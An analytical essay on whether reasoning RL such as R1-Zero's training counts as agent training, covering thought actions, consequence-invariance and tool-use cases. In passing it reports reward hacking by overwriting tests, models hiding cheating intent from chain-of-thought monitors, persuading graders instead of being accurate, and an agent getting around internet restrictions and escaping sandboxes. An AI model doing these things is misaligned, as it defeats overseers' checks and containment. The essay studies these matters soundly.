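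Without the working, no model got more than 7.2% right. With it, scores ranged from 28.5% for Tulu-2-7b to 96.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 5.1% without it. Llama-2-7b rose from 0% to 48.8%. So the models answer much better from a good thought state, as the theorem requires. But the models were given correct partial sums, which also left them with an easier sum. The experiment doesn't measure how often they would have written that working themselves, or got it right, and Hanna and Corrado didn't train these models with RL.

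One experiment used RL to train a small network in a five-by-five grid. The network could move, or output one of three letters that had no effect on the grid. In pretraining it had imitated a player who output A before heading for the lower right corner and B before heading for the upper left. The new task was to visit both corners in that order, with a reward only for success. The network learned this much faster than an identical one that couldn't output letters. It learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second. The network without letters eventually succeeded too, but by an odd route. Two or three moves downwards in a row also triggered its habit of heading for the lower right, so ordinary moves served the same function as thoughts.

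### Learning which computations to perform

The grid experiment gives some support to people who count thinking as acting. RL treats thoughts and outward actions alike. When a model in training writes that it should check a result by a second method, and the check leads to a right answer, that sentence becomes more probable because of its effect on the text that followed. Engineers ordinarily use "control" to mean choosing an input for its effect on a later process, which here is the model's own computation. AI researchers use "metareasoning" to mean choosing which computations to perform and when to stop. In the thought MDP with a discount, thinking stops once another thought would improve the eventual action too little to make up for the delay.

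The idea is older than reasoning models. Hanna and Corrado recount that researchers in 2001 gave an RL agent actions for writing to its own memory, alongside its ordinary actions.

The essayist Gwern goes much further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He was responding to a proposal that developers build only "tool" AIs, which give people information and leave the acting to them. Gwern argues that a good tool needs to make internal choices, such as which parts of an input deserve more attention and which problems deserve more computation, because a system that can make these choices gets better results for the same effort. Since these are decision problems, he concludes that the methods that train agents will also train the best tools. He also denies that there is a hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment. He sees only layers, running from the core of the program out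 to the world, and thinks a system does better the more of them it can model and control.

Gwern's argument has aged well as a claim about performance, since R1-Zero is more or less a tool that improved by learning to steer its own computation. But it is much too broad as a test for agent training. Gwern's examples of internal actions include attention, which is how a network weights parts of its input, and practically every large language model uses attention from pretraining onwards. If attention made training agentic, training a model to imitate web pages would count as agent training too. The narrower claim about RL is better, because in RL the model tries different lines of reasoning and keeps those that work, whereas pretraining adjusts attention to predict a token that is already known.

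The obvious reply is that in single-turn training, a thought affects only the model's own later text. It can't spend money, delete a file or limit what anyone else can do. The model can't erase a bad line of reasoning, but it can reject it and carry on, using some extra tokens. Any program that stores an intermediate result and uses it later affects its own computation in this loose sense. On this view, R1-Zero learned to prepare for a single action, its final answer, and the thousands of reasoning steps before it aren't actions themselves.

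### A calculator, a chess program and a person

A calculator could have two methods of multiplication, one faster for short numbers and one faster for very long ones. If its designer fixed the length at which it switches, it would select its computations by a rule, and nobody would call it an agent. If it instead learned the switching point by RL, with a reward for speed, it would have learned to control its own computation. It would then meet the test that defenders of thinking as action propose, but it would still seem to be a calculator. Gwern quotes Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, recommending learned choices like this throughout compilers and operating systems, and a definition that makes each of them an agent would not help a regulator much.

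A chess program that searches millions of positions before a move is a harder case to classify. The search doesn't change the board, so its steps look like thought actions, although a conventional program follows a search procedure that its programmers wrote. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed the distinction between tools and agents that Gwern attacks, listed the chess program Rybka as a tool, because a tool calculates the best action and displays it, while an agent carries it out. The same search can be part of either. A program that shows a player the best move it finds is a tool, and one that plays the whole game against an opponent is an agent in at least a modest sense. Searching improves its play, but it would still be an agent if it didn't search at all.

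A person adding 5,709 and 2,890 in her head is plainly doing something, even though nothing outside her head changes. She can round the numbers first, start again, or decide that the sum isn't worth the effort. So the argument that thinking isn't acting can't rest merely on where the steps take place. But she seems to have more control over her steps than a reasoning model has over its own. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which models followed instructions about their final answers far more often than instructions about their chains of thought, and RL with a verifier cut their ability to control their chains of thought by more than a factor of ten.

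A person adding up numbers is already an agent, with some reason for wanting the total and some use for it afterwards, so the arithmetic isn't what makes her one. During training, R1-Zero had only a problem and a score. Whether its learned planning amounts to having goals is a separate question from whether the planning steps are actions.

Thought actions are actions in RL's technical sense, and a model that learns to reason learns to control something. But many ordinary programs have this kind of control too, so it isn't enough to make a training process agentic. Calling R1-Zero's training agentic requires a further reason, based either on the effects of its answers once submitted or on what the trained model is like.

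### When the grader doesn't read the reasoning

R1-Zero's training changed its reasoning even though the verifier did not grade that reasoning. The updates made derivations that ended in correct answers more likely. An examiner who marks only the last line influences how pupils work in much the same way.

Grading the reasoning changes which kind of action it is. Hanna and Corrado define thought actions as outputs that don't affect how the response is evaluated, so once a grader scores the chain of thought, those tokens become environment actions, even if the text is the same. The model can then earn reward by writing reasoning that scores well, whether or not it helps with the answer. DeepSeek used a mild form of this grading when it rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language.

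Developers have a practical reason to keep graders from seeing a model's chain of thought. They monitor chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which makes it easier to catch. If graders penalised such remarks, a model might learn to leave them out and keep cheating. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for the safety documentation that OpenAI thinks developers should have before they continue a frontier RL run. One of them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

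OpenAI's practice has not always matched that recommendation. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses RL runs for recent OpenAI models in which graders that fed into the reward accidentally saw chains of thought. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. By Hanna and Corrado's definition, some of the reasoning in those runs was no longer purely thought, though neither the models nor their users could easily have told.

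Hiding the reasoning from the grader therefore helps keep thought actions distinct from environment actions. But it doesn't distinguish reasoning training from agent training, because many agents are also trained only on a final reward.

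## Does the training involve an environment and consequences?

During R1-Zero's maths training, the verifier scored each answer, and nobody had to read or act on it. An agent at work normally changes something, such as a file, a web page or a customer's order. If agent training requires an environment in which actions have consequences, then whether R1-Zero's training qualifies depends on whether an answer key counts as an environment and a score counts as a consequence.

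### Three meanings of "environment"

RL researchers use the word "environment" for at least three things:

- a set of problems with a verifier, which supplies a question and later returns a score;
- a system that returns outside observations during the episode, such as a search engine, a terminal or a game board;
- the world that the outputs affect, including the people who read them.

Training often has an environment that responds to the model or consequences outside the program, one without the other. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the model gets a new board after every turn, but nothing outside the program changes. When a company trains a chatbot on whether customers click a link after a single reply, the model gets nothing back before the reward, but its reply changes what a person does. R1-Zero's maths training had neither, since it involved only the problem set and the verifier.

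Developers rarely distinguish between these meanings. Wang and colleagues, for instance, call even the one-turn gambling task in *RAGEN* an environment. Junyang Lin writes in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* (2026) that the environment in agentic RL is "no longer a static verifier", which implies that the verifier was the environment in reasoning RL.

Lin, who worked on the Qwen language models, describes an agent as a system that can plan, decide when to act, use tools, take in feedback, revise its strategy and keep going over long horizons. He says an agent is defined by "closed-loop interaction with the world". In a closed loop, a system's actions affect what it observes next, and those observations affect its next actions. R1-Zero's episodes had no such loop, so its training wasn't agent training by this definition. Lin says the industry is now shifting from training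 models to training agents.

Part of the difference he has in mind is practical. Software for reasoning RL can mostly treat each attempt as a self-contained piece of text with a clean evaluator, while software for agentic RL has to run browsers, terminals and simulators alongside the model. Expensive processors sit idle until a program finishes.

R1-Zero's training also has a closed loop, but it runs through the whole training process instead of a single episode. The model's answers affected its scores, the scores changed the model, and the changed model answered later problems. Lin's list of abilities suggests that he means a loop within the episode, since a model can't revise a plan after a failure it never sees. Still, anyone who defines agents by feedback has to say whether the feedback must come within an episode.

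### Training that ignores consequences

A stricter standard depends on what the training rewards. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system whose core, the Predictor, takes a question and returns a probability. It is meant to forecast what agents will do and what actions will cause, without choosing its answers to influence what happens. They therefore require consequence-invariance, which means that training never selects a model for the effects its deployed outputs have on the world.

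Under the informal version of the requirement, the training objective, the update rule and the choice of which saved model version to keep may not reward, penalise or rank a model because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. The Predictor can still learn about consequences. For example, training may penalise it for forecasting a bank failure incorrectly, but not because its forecast caused the bank to fail.

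Bengio and colleagues say this excludes two things. The first is on-policy feedback from deployment, in which the model's deployed outputs generate training updates or later events determine which version is kept. A record of how a forecast affected the world may still enter the dataset for a separate, later training run as one more observation. The second is RL with a reward that induces a preference over future states of the world.

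The formal version uses relabelled futures. Let σ be a one-to-one relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior, the probabilities the system starts from before seeing any data. Swapping heads and tails for every fair coin toss still to come is an example. For a predictor Q, write σQ for the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the relabelled question. A training objective J is consequence-invariant if

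J(Q) = J(σQ) for every such σ.

The training process must also treat relabelled models alike, meaning that an update from σQ to σQ′ must be as probable as one from Q to Q′. An objective that favoured a predictor for bringing about heads would fail this condition, because swapping heads and tails would reverse which predictors it favoured. Bengio and colleagues describe the link between the formal and informal versions as a claim rather than a theorem, and leave the exact relationship to future work. They also concede that the formal condition is hard to test or certify from a model's behaviour.

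In Bengio and colleagues' worked example, a counter moves one step left or right along the whole numbers. The chance of a step to the right equals the probability that the predictor publishes, if that is between 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to another. A predictor that steered the counter to +3 would publish 3/4 at every position below 3, including +2 and −2. But the mirror image of a step right from −2 is a step left from +2, and a consequence-invariant predictor must give the two the same probability. If it publishes 3/4 at +2, it must publish 1/4 at −2, which pushes the counter away from +3. It could still steer the counter to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. This protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse.

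A dangerous predictor might also arise by accident, for instance because a goal-directed process had formed inside the network without any reward for it. Bengio and colleagues answer this with a bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, measured over the random predictors that training could start from. C is the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the bound would be one in ten thousand. They argue that R is tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors, and that C should stay small because no training signal favours those harms. So consequence-invariance removes one cause of goal-directed behaviour, and the bound depends on further assumptions about the other causes.

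### Does maths training with an answer key break these rules?

Bengio and colleagues criticise RL from human feedback because it rewards outputs for their effects on evaluators. The next few paragraphs apply their rules to R1-Zero's maths training, which is an inference from those rules and not one of their results.

The informal rule seems easy to satisfy, because the score depends only on the question, the answer and the answer key. It would be the same whether the answer later helped or misled someone. Keeping the version of the model that does best on a fixed test would also satisfy the rule, but keeping the version that users liked best in a trial would break it.

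On-policy feedback is less clear, because R1-Zero learned from its own samples. But these were training samples that DeepSeek never deployed. The objective doesn't really depend on releasing them, either. With a reward of 1 for the right answer c to question x and 0 for anything else, the expected reward is simply the probability of answering correctly,

π(c | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) π(c | x, z),

where the sum runs over every possible chain of thought z. With a short enough list of possible chains, one could calculate this without sampling anything.

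The gradient of the expected reward is π(c | x) ∇ log π(c | x), where π(c | x) is the model's probability of answering question x correctly. Supervised learning on the right answer, summed over the same chains of thought, would use ∇ log π(c | x). The two gradients point in the same direction for any one question, but plain RL gives less weight to questions that the model seldom gets right. It would be odd if this difference in weighting meant that RL selects for consequences while supervised learning ignores them.

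The Predictor's training also uses samples. A component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, much as a chain of thought does, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities and learns from the resulting updates. So Bengio and colleagues can't mean to exclude every update based on text that the system itself generated.

That leaves the ban on preferences over future states. One could describe the verifier's reward as a preference for a future in which a program records a 1, but as long as the verifier works, the model can bring about that future only by writing the answer in the key. The developer fixed the key before the episode began, so relabelling the future doesn't change the maths questions or their answers. On those questions σQ and Q are therefore identical, so J(σQ) = J(Q).

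It is harder to tell whether the training process meets the formal condition. An update on maths problems changes weights that the model also uses to answer questions about the future, and nothing guarantees that those answers change symmetrically. The Predictor has the same problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to stop errors on future questions from influencing beliefs about the past, but say they have not yet analysed whether it satisfies the condition.

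Programming problems are a weaker case than maths, because the submitted code acts on a computer when the verifier runs it. A submission might overwrite the tests, or make the testing program stop early and report success. The reward would then depend on what the submission did to the computer as well as on whether it solved the problem. Good isolation prevents most of this, but isolation is unrelated to the number of turns. Lin expects such cheating to become much more dangerous once models have tools, and gives the example of a model using search to look up the answers during training.

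None of this would make R1-Zero a disinterested predictor. Unlike Bengio and colleagues' Predictor, R1-Zero starts from a pretrained language model, and they think pretraining on human text plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives.

### A key, a judge and a forecast

The kind of grader matters more here than episode length. If the grader uses a fixed answer key, the model's output can't change the right answer or make a wrong answer score well.

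Training is different when the reward comes from a human judge who can be persuaded. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and the judge approves 90% of plainly written right answers and 20% of plainly written wrong ones. The average reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If the model learns to get 70% right and still writes plainly, the reward rises to 0.69. If it gets no better at maths but writes so confidently that the judge approves 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the reward rises to 0.775. Persuasive writing therefore raises the reward more than a 20-point gain in accuracy does. The correct answers to the questions stay the same throughout, but the reward now depends partly on the model's influence over the judge.

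Replacing the person with a program doesn't necessarily solve this. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) discusses a proposal to train content recommenders on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of on real clicks, to remove any incentive to change users' opinions. But developers commonly build such a model from past clicks, which reflect how people responded to earlier recommendations. If people responded differently, the model would predict different clicks, and training would produce a different recommender.

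The same reasoning seems to apply to reward models trained on people's ratings. The ratings contain information about what persuades people, and the model being trained can learn to exploit it, even though no one is persuaded during training. This concern applies to the last stage of R1's training but not to R1-Zero.

A forecast can change the right answer itself. Imagine a bank that has a 30% chance of failing if a forecaster publishes any probability below 50%. If the forecaster publishes 50% or more, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the chance rises to 98%. Bengio and colleagues call a forecast q consistent if it still holds after taking account of its own publication:

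q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where "do" means treating publication as an action that may have effects. Both 30% and 98% pass. Now suppose the developer trains the forecaster by RL on what happens to the bank, with a penalty equal to the squared error. For a forecast p that matches the true chance, the average penalty is p(1 − p). That comes to 0.21 for the 30% forecast and about 0.02 for the 98% forecast. Training therefore favours the forecast that ruins the bank, even though nobody rewarded bank failures, because a ruined bank is easier to predict.

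Bengio and colleagues would have separate software choose between consistent forecasts using explicit, audited criteria, and would not use the result as a training signal. A developer could also train only on banks whose fate was known before training began, so that the outcome is again a fixed answer key.

Single-turn training can include judges and forecasts, neither of which requires a tool or an observation during the episode. A long game of Sokoban involves dozens of observations but no influence on anyone. Episode structure, which the survey uses to define its one-step category, is therefore a weak indicator of whether training rewards a model for influencing the world.

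### Would the system behave differently if its outputs had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that fits a pipe perfectly blocks water well, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest positive case is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and goes left or right, but one time in four it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left finds it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three times in four, going left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left.

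The full method represents each variable together with its mechanism, the rule by which other variables determine it. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the system's decision rule responds. The experimenter then cuts the candidate decision off from its effects and repeats the check. If the decision rule still responds, it wasn't responding for the sake of those effects, and the variable isn't a decision.

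For Kenton and colleagues, whether a trained system counts as an agent depends on whether one includes the process that created it. A finished thermostat won't adapt if someone turns the heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. The thermostat and its design process together therefore count as an agent, but the thermostat alone does not. Likewise, the RL training process counts as an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally doesn't.

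They don't discuss language models, so the table below extends their test. The question is whether retraining after each change would produce a model that behaves differently.

| Change before retraining | Next-token pretraining | Maths RL with a fixed key | Tool-use RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scoring rule favours the opposite outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software hides each line of working once the model has written it | No | Yes | Yes |
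| A tool's commands have different effects | No | No | Yes |
| Users respond differently to the deployed model's answers | No | No | Only if the reward depends on users |

All three processes respond to the scoring rule. Maths RL also passes the second check on this row, because GRPO learns nothing when every answer gets the same score, whatever the key contains. So if the score is among the variables, pretraining also counts as an agent. This reading fits one of Kenton and colleagues' own examples. They classify a "critic", a component that predicts rewards and tries to minimise its squared error, as an agent.

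Pretraining differs from both kinds of RL in the row about hidden working. In pretraining, the next token the model reads comes from the training text, whatever the model predicted, whereas in maths RL the model reads what it has written. But this only shows that the model learns to control its own computation, as the self-tuning calculator did.

Maths RL differs from tool-use RL only in the row about tools. In tool-use RL, if a delete command archived files instead of erasing them, a model retrained with that command might use it much more freely. R1-Zero's maths training had no commands whose effects could be changed.

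So the causal test can draw the boundary in three different places, depending on which variables one includes. Kenton and colleagues accept this and advise choosing variables that represent the aspects of the environment one is concerned with. Someone worried about AI systems that act on files, bank accounts or people would include those as variables, and maths RL with a fixed answer key would then not count as training an agent. Training with a persuadable judge would still count, because a change in what persuades the judge would change the trained model.

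Whether the finished model passes the test is less settled. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because people usually adapt when told that their actions now have different consequences. One can tell a language model the same thing without changing its weights. If told in a prompt that a contest now gives points for wrong answers, a frozen model might deliberately answer wrongly. It would then pass a simple version of the test and be an exception to the claim that frozen policies generally fail. Whether this happens depends on how particular models behave, whatever kind of episode they were trained on.

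### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI recently defined the scope of a pause partly by tool use. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access, the company said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models.

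In this sentence, "with tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference, the ordinary running of a trained model. IANS takes it to apply only to inference, in which case the pause also covered training on maths problems without tools. If it applies to all three, such training could have continued.

OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI barred internet access before it restarted training.

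These decisions were about containment. Tools give a model a route to other computers, which is reason enough to pause their use, whether or not OpenAI regards a model trained without them as an agent. A rule based on tool use would also need to cover cases where the model calls no tools but the verifier runs its code. This happens in single-turn training on programming problems, where the program runs on a real machine even though the model never sees what it does.

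## Cases between single-turn reasoning and agent training

A programming problem without tools and a maths problem with a code interpreter both fall somewhere between R1-Zero's maths training and training an agent to repair software. With an interpreter, the model sees what its code does, unlike in single-turn programming, but all it has to produce is a number. Four yes-or-no questions keep these features apart:

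1. Does the model take more than one environment action in an episode?
2. Does it receive outside observations?
3. Do its outputs change anything beyond the text?
4. Does the reward depend on that change?

Any tool call briefly changes something inside a computer, so the third question needs a rule for which changes count. In the table below, a change counts only if it would remain after the developer deleted the transcript and reset the training software. The recorded score doesn't count, since every kind of RL produces one. An asterisk marks an entry that a reasonable person could dispute.

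| Case | Several environment actions? | Outside observations? | Change beyond the text? | Reward depends on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answer checked against a key | No | No | No | No |
| Code tested only after submission | No | No | No* | No* |
| Rounds of self-correction using only the model's own text | No* | No* | No | No |
| Maths with a code interpreter | Yes | Yes | No* | No |
| Maths with web search | Yes | Yes | No* | No |
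| Formal proof in Lean, one step at a time | Yes | Yes | No* | No* |
| A single answer that triggers a real purchase | No | No* | Yes | Yes* |

A definition of agent training based on turns uses the first two columns and counts the interpreter, web search and Lean as agentic. Someone worried about effects on the world would use the last two columns, where only the purchase gets a yes, so no case is agentic under both definitions.

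### Code and self-correction

The verifier for a programming problem normally runs the submission on an isolated machine and then deletes the machine. No changes remain, so the table has two noes for this case. Under a looser rule that counted temporary changes, both would become yes, because the reward depends on what the program did while it ran. Both noes also depend on the isolation working. A submission that reached the internet could make a change there that deleting the machine would not undo.

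Self-correction is less agentic than it looks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a self-correction loop that DeepSeek used to test an experimental model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model wrote a proof, then evaluated and revised it until it gave itself full marks or reached a limit on revisions. It scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The loop was a test procedure, but a developer could also train a model on it, with one reward for the final version.

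The drafts in such an episode change only the model's working text and receive no reward, so they are thought actions, even if the episode could be counted as having ten turns. The loop is much like a long chain of thought in which the model checks its work. If the verifier scored every draft, each one would become an environment action. Criticism written by a different model would be an outside observation.

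Criticism from a second copy of the same model is harder to classify. The same policy wrote the criticism, so strictly nothing has come from outside, but a copy that sees only the draft, without the working that led to it, may well detect an error that the first copy repeatedly missed. The program might also insert a standard message between rounds, such as "check your answer again". The model didn't write this message, but it is the same whether the draft is right or wrong, so it gives the model no information about the draft.

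### Maths with an interpreter

The model in *AgentMath* writes reasoning and a block of Python code, then pauses while an isolated machine runs the code and adds the output to the text. The model then continues writing. To teach it this routine, the researchers started from 346,000 correct solutions by a later version of R1 and used another DeepSeek model to replace laborious calculations with code. They ran the code, discarded faulty samples and added 14,000 examples of repairing a failed program. This gave them 316,000 samples for supervised fine-tuning, averaging 8.3 tool calls each.

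They then applied RL on 42,000 harder problems, raising the limits in stages from 48 calls and 48,000 tokens per answer to 96 calls and 96,000 tokens. For the version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), accuracy rose from 78.4% to 89.8% on AIME 2024 and from 72.2% to 84.7% on AIME 2025. A version with 30 billion parameters reached 90.6% and 86.4%. For that version on HMMT 2025, a harder competition, the paper reports 73.8% in its results table but 78.9% in its conclusion.

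The researchers also compared training with and without the interpreter. Both versions started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and used 20,000 supervised samples, with calculations written in code for the version with the interpreter and in words for the version without it.

| Training | AIME 2024 before RL (%) | AIME 2024 after RL (%) | AIME 2025 before RL (%) | AIME 2025 after RL (%) | RL steps |
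|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 57.1 | 68.7 | 49.2 | 57.5 | about 1,600 |
| With interpreter | 60.5 | 76.2 | 53.3 | 67.5 | about 400 |

This is close to a direct comparison of single-turn reasoning RL with agentic RL, and the agentic version learned more in a quarter of the steps. But it doesn't isolate the effect of multiple turns, because the interpreter also does arithmetic without errors. A sufficiently careful model could have worked out the interpreter's output itself, as with the board in the peg puzzle.

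The reward has an odd feature too. A wrong answer earns 0 and a right one earns 1, plus a bonus if the model used code:

bonus = min(1, 0.1 + 0.01 × number of code calls).

A right answer with 10 calls therefore gets a reward of 1.2, one with 60 calls gets 1.7, and one with 90 or more gets 2, twice as much as a right answer without code. The paper describes the bonus as encouraging efficient use of computing resources, but the formula rewards more calls whether or not they help. During RL, the average number of calls rose from 27 to 31 per problem, and code use rose from 70% to 95%. Some of that increase may be due to the bonus rather than a better strategy. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, a study of smaller models on similar problems, found that fewer, more deliberate calls worked better.

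The bonus depends on the number of calls, not on any changes the code leaves in the interpreter, so the last column is still "no" even under the looser rule that counts temporary changes. Under that rule, the reward for single-turn programming would depend on the model's effects on a computer, but the reward in *AgentMath*, which most people would call more agentic, would not.

The researchers lacked the computing power to run RL on the paper's largest model, which has 235 billion parameters, so they trained it to call the interpreter purely by imitation. It scored 93.4% on AIME 2024, higher than either of the smaller versions. A model can therefore work in an agent's loop without agentic RL, as GPT-4 did in AutoGPT.

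### Maths with a search engine

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* contrasts self-contained generation with tool use, which it says brings external information into training. This is clearly true of a search engine, which can return a recent web page whose contents a model couldn't work out by reasoning. It is a stretch for a calculator, because a model could work out the same results itself.

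The page may also contain the answer. In a footnote to its announcement of the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that a model with browsing could sometimes find exact answers to test questions online, for instance in blog posts. OpenAI blocked some websites, used another model to look for such cases, and marked them as incorrect. In training, a copied answer would earn the same reward as one the model worked out, so adding search can change what the model learns even though the questions and answer key stay the same.

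According to the table, a search leaves no change beyond the text, though the search company may keep a record of the query that a reset wouldn't delete. It seems reasonable to ignore that record. A tool that can open any web address is different, because opening some addresses confirms a subscription or cancels a booking.

### Formal proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A person or model builds a proof with commands called tactics, and after each one Lean shows the new proof state, which lists the known facts and the remaining goals. Suppose the task is to prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". The first tactic adds "P and Q" to the known facts, leaving "Q and P" as the goal. The second splits the goal into two, Q and P. Two more tactics prove these from the known fact, and Lean reports that no goals remain. Zhang and colleagues note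 that researchers commonly treat this process as an MDP in which each tactic is an action.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, a system that combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, the RL algorithm that had learned chess, shogi and Go. A second language model translated about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for proofs or disproofs by trying possible steps, and each verified proof reinforced its language model. Training ran for weeks on millions of problems. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. During the contest, it also kept training on variations of the problems it was trying to solve.

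AlphaProof has every structural feature that single-turn reasoning RL lacks. It takes many actions per proof and responds to each proof state. But its actions change nothing outside the software. If the proof state were deleted, running the same tactics again in Lean would reproduce it. The search relies on this to return to an earlier state when an approach fails. In the turn-by-turn peg puzzle, by contrast, a submitted jump was final.

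The asterisks are there because the reward does depend on the proof state inside Lean, which must have no goals left. Someone could reasonably call that state an environment that the model changes. RL researchers call Go programs agents even though a game of Go can take place entirely inside a computer, so their sense of the word doesn't require effects on the wider world.

Whether theorem proving in Lean is single-turn also depends on the interface. A model can write an entire proof and submit it once, which is single-turn reasoning RL. It can also submit a whole proof, read the error messages and try again. The system in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) submits one lemma at a time and can search for existing theorems, while AlphaProof works with individual proof steps. The reward can be the same in all these set-ups, since theorem-proving systems typically receive one success signal for the completed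 proof, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes. But the interface may make a large difference to what a system can prove. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a system may be unable to complete a hard proof in one attempt but able to do so if it proves subgoals separately first.

A checker can even reward individual steps without showing the model anything. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), Lean splits a complete proof into tactics and identifies where the proof fails, and the training program uses this as well as the overall verdict. If the third of five tactics fails, the last two don't count either. The survey treats rewards for individual steps as typical of agentic RL, but a model that writes the whole proof before any checking still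 has only one turn.

### A single answer that buys something

Suppose a grocer connects a language model to the shop's ordering system. Each evening the model receives the day's sales figures, reasons for a few thousand tokens and writes one line, such as "40 crates of oranges". Software places the order, and the episode ends. A week later, the developer uses the shop's profit on the oranges as the reward.

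This invented case is single-turn however turns are counted, because the model makes one submission and sees nothing between the sales figures and the reward. But the order spends money and fills a lorry, and repeating the episode would buy another 40 crates. Training favours orders for their effects in the shop, which violates consequence-invariance.

The last entry in the row depends on the developer's choice of reward. If the reward measured how closely the model's order matched an experienced buyer's for the same day, the oranges would still arrive, but the reward would no longer depend on what happened to them. Training would then favour predicting the buyer's order. With the profit reward, the model might learn to order in ways that no buyer would. The grocer would dislike some of these, such as ordering too little of everything that spoils.

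The entry for outside observations is open to dispute because each evening's order can affect the next day's sales. If Monday's order was too small, the shelves were empty on Tuesday, and Tuesday's sales figures reflect that. The model therefore reads about the results of its earlier actions, but at the start of a new episode. A developer who joined seven evenings into one episode would have a multi-turn agent doing the same job in the same shop. This would change the training, since the developer could then reward Monday's order for its effect on the rest of the week. But if a rule applied only to multi-turn training, developers could easily avoid it by keeping the evenings as separate episodes.

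A rule meant to cover both Lean and the shop would have to include both interaction and effects on the world, because Lean involves interaction at every step but no such effects, while the shop has effects but no interaction during an episode.

### Reasoning and tool use in one model

These cases assume that a developer trains a model on one kind of task, but in 2025 and 2026 developers increasingly combined several kinds. OpenAI says it used RL to train o3 and o4-mini to use tools and to reason about when to use them. According to OpenAI's system card, the models can crop an image, search the web or run Python in the middle of a chain of thought. OpenAI also says it increased the computing power for RL by another factor of ten, but it doesn't say how much of that went to tasks with tools.

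DeepSeek disclosed more about DeepSeek-V3.2. It first trained specialist models with RL in six areas: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. The specialists then wrote training data for the final model, which also went through an RL stage that mixed reasoning, agent tasks and training on human preferences. DeepSeek lists the agent tasks:

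| Type of agent task | Number of tasks | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Real search services |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real coding tools |
| Problems with a code interpreter | 5,908 | Real Python notebooks |
| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | Synthetic |

These add up to 85,267, but DeepSeek gives no matching figure for reasoning problems and doesn't say how often training used each type. The type of problem also does little to distinguish single-turn reasoning from agent training. One programming exercise, swapping every two neighbouring items in a list, appears in the report in three forms. The model reasons without tools in one, calls a Python tool without a separate chain of thought in another, and can run code up to 20 times while it reasons in the third.

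Other developers train in sequence. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open recipe that starts with supervised fine-tuning, continues with RL on reasoning, coding and instruction-following, then has three agent stages and ends with preference training, each stage starting from the model the previous one produced. Reasoning and coding come first because their rewards are the hardest to game. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) also puts reasoning RL before agentic RL. The percentages it publishes are for supervised fine-tuning, where the agentic share of the tokens rises from 5.7% in the first stage to 29.5% in the second and 68.9% in the third, while the share for reasoning in science and mathematics falls from 82.7% to 22.4%. The percentages for the RL stages could be quite different.

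Some projects mix different kinds of task in training. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), the researchers added 4,000 search or maths problems to their tool-use tasks and trained on the combined set with GRPO. They worried that abstract maths would fit poorly with the context-rich tool-use tasks, so they had a language model rewrite each problem as a scenario.

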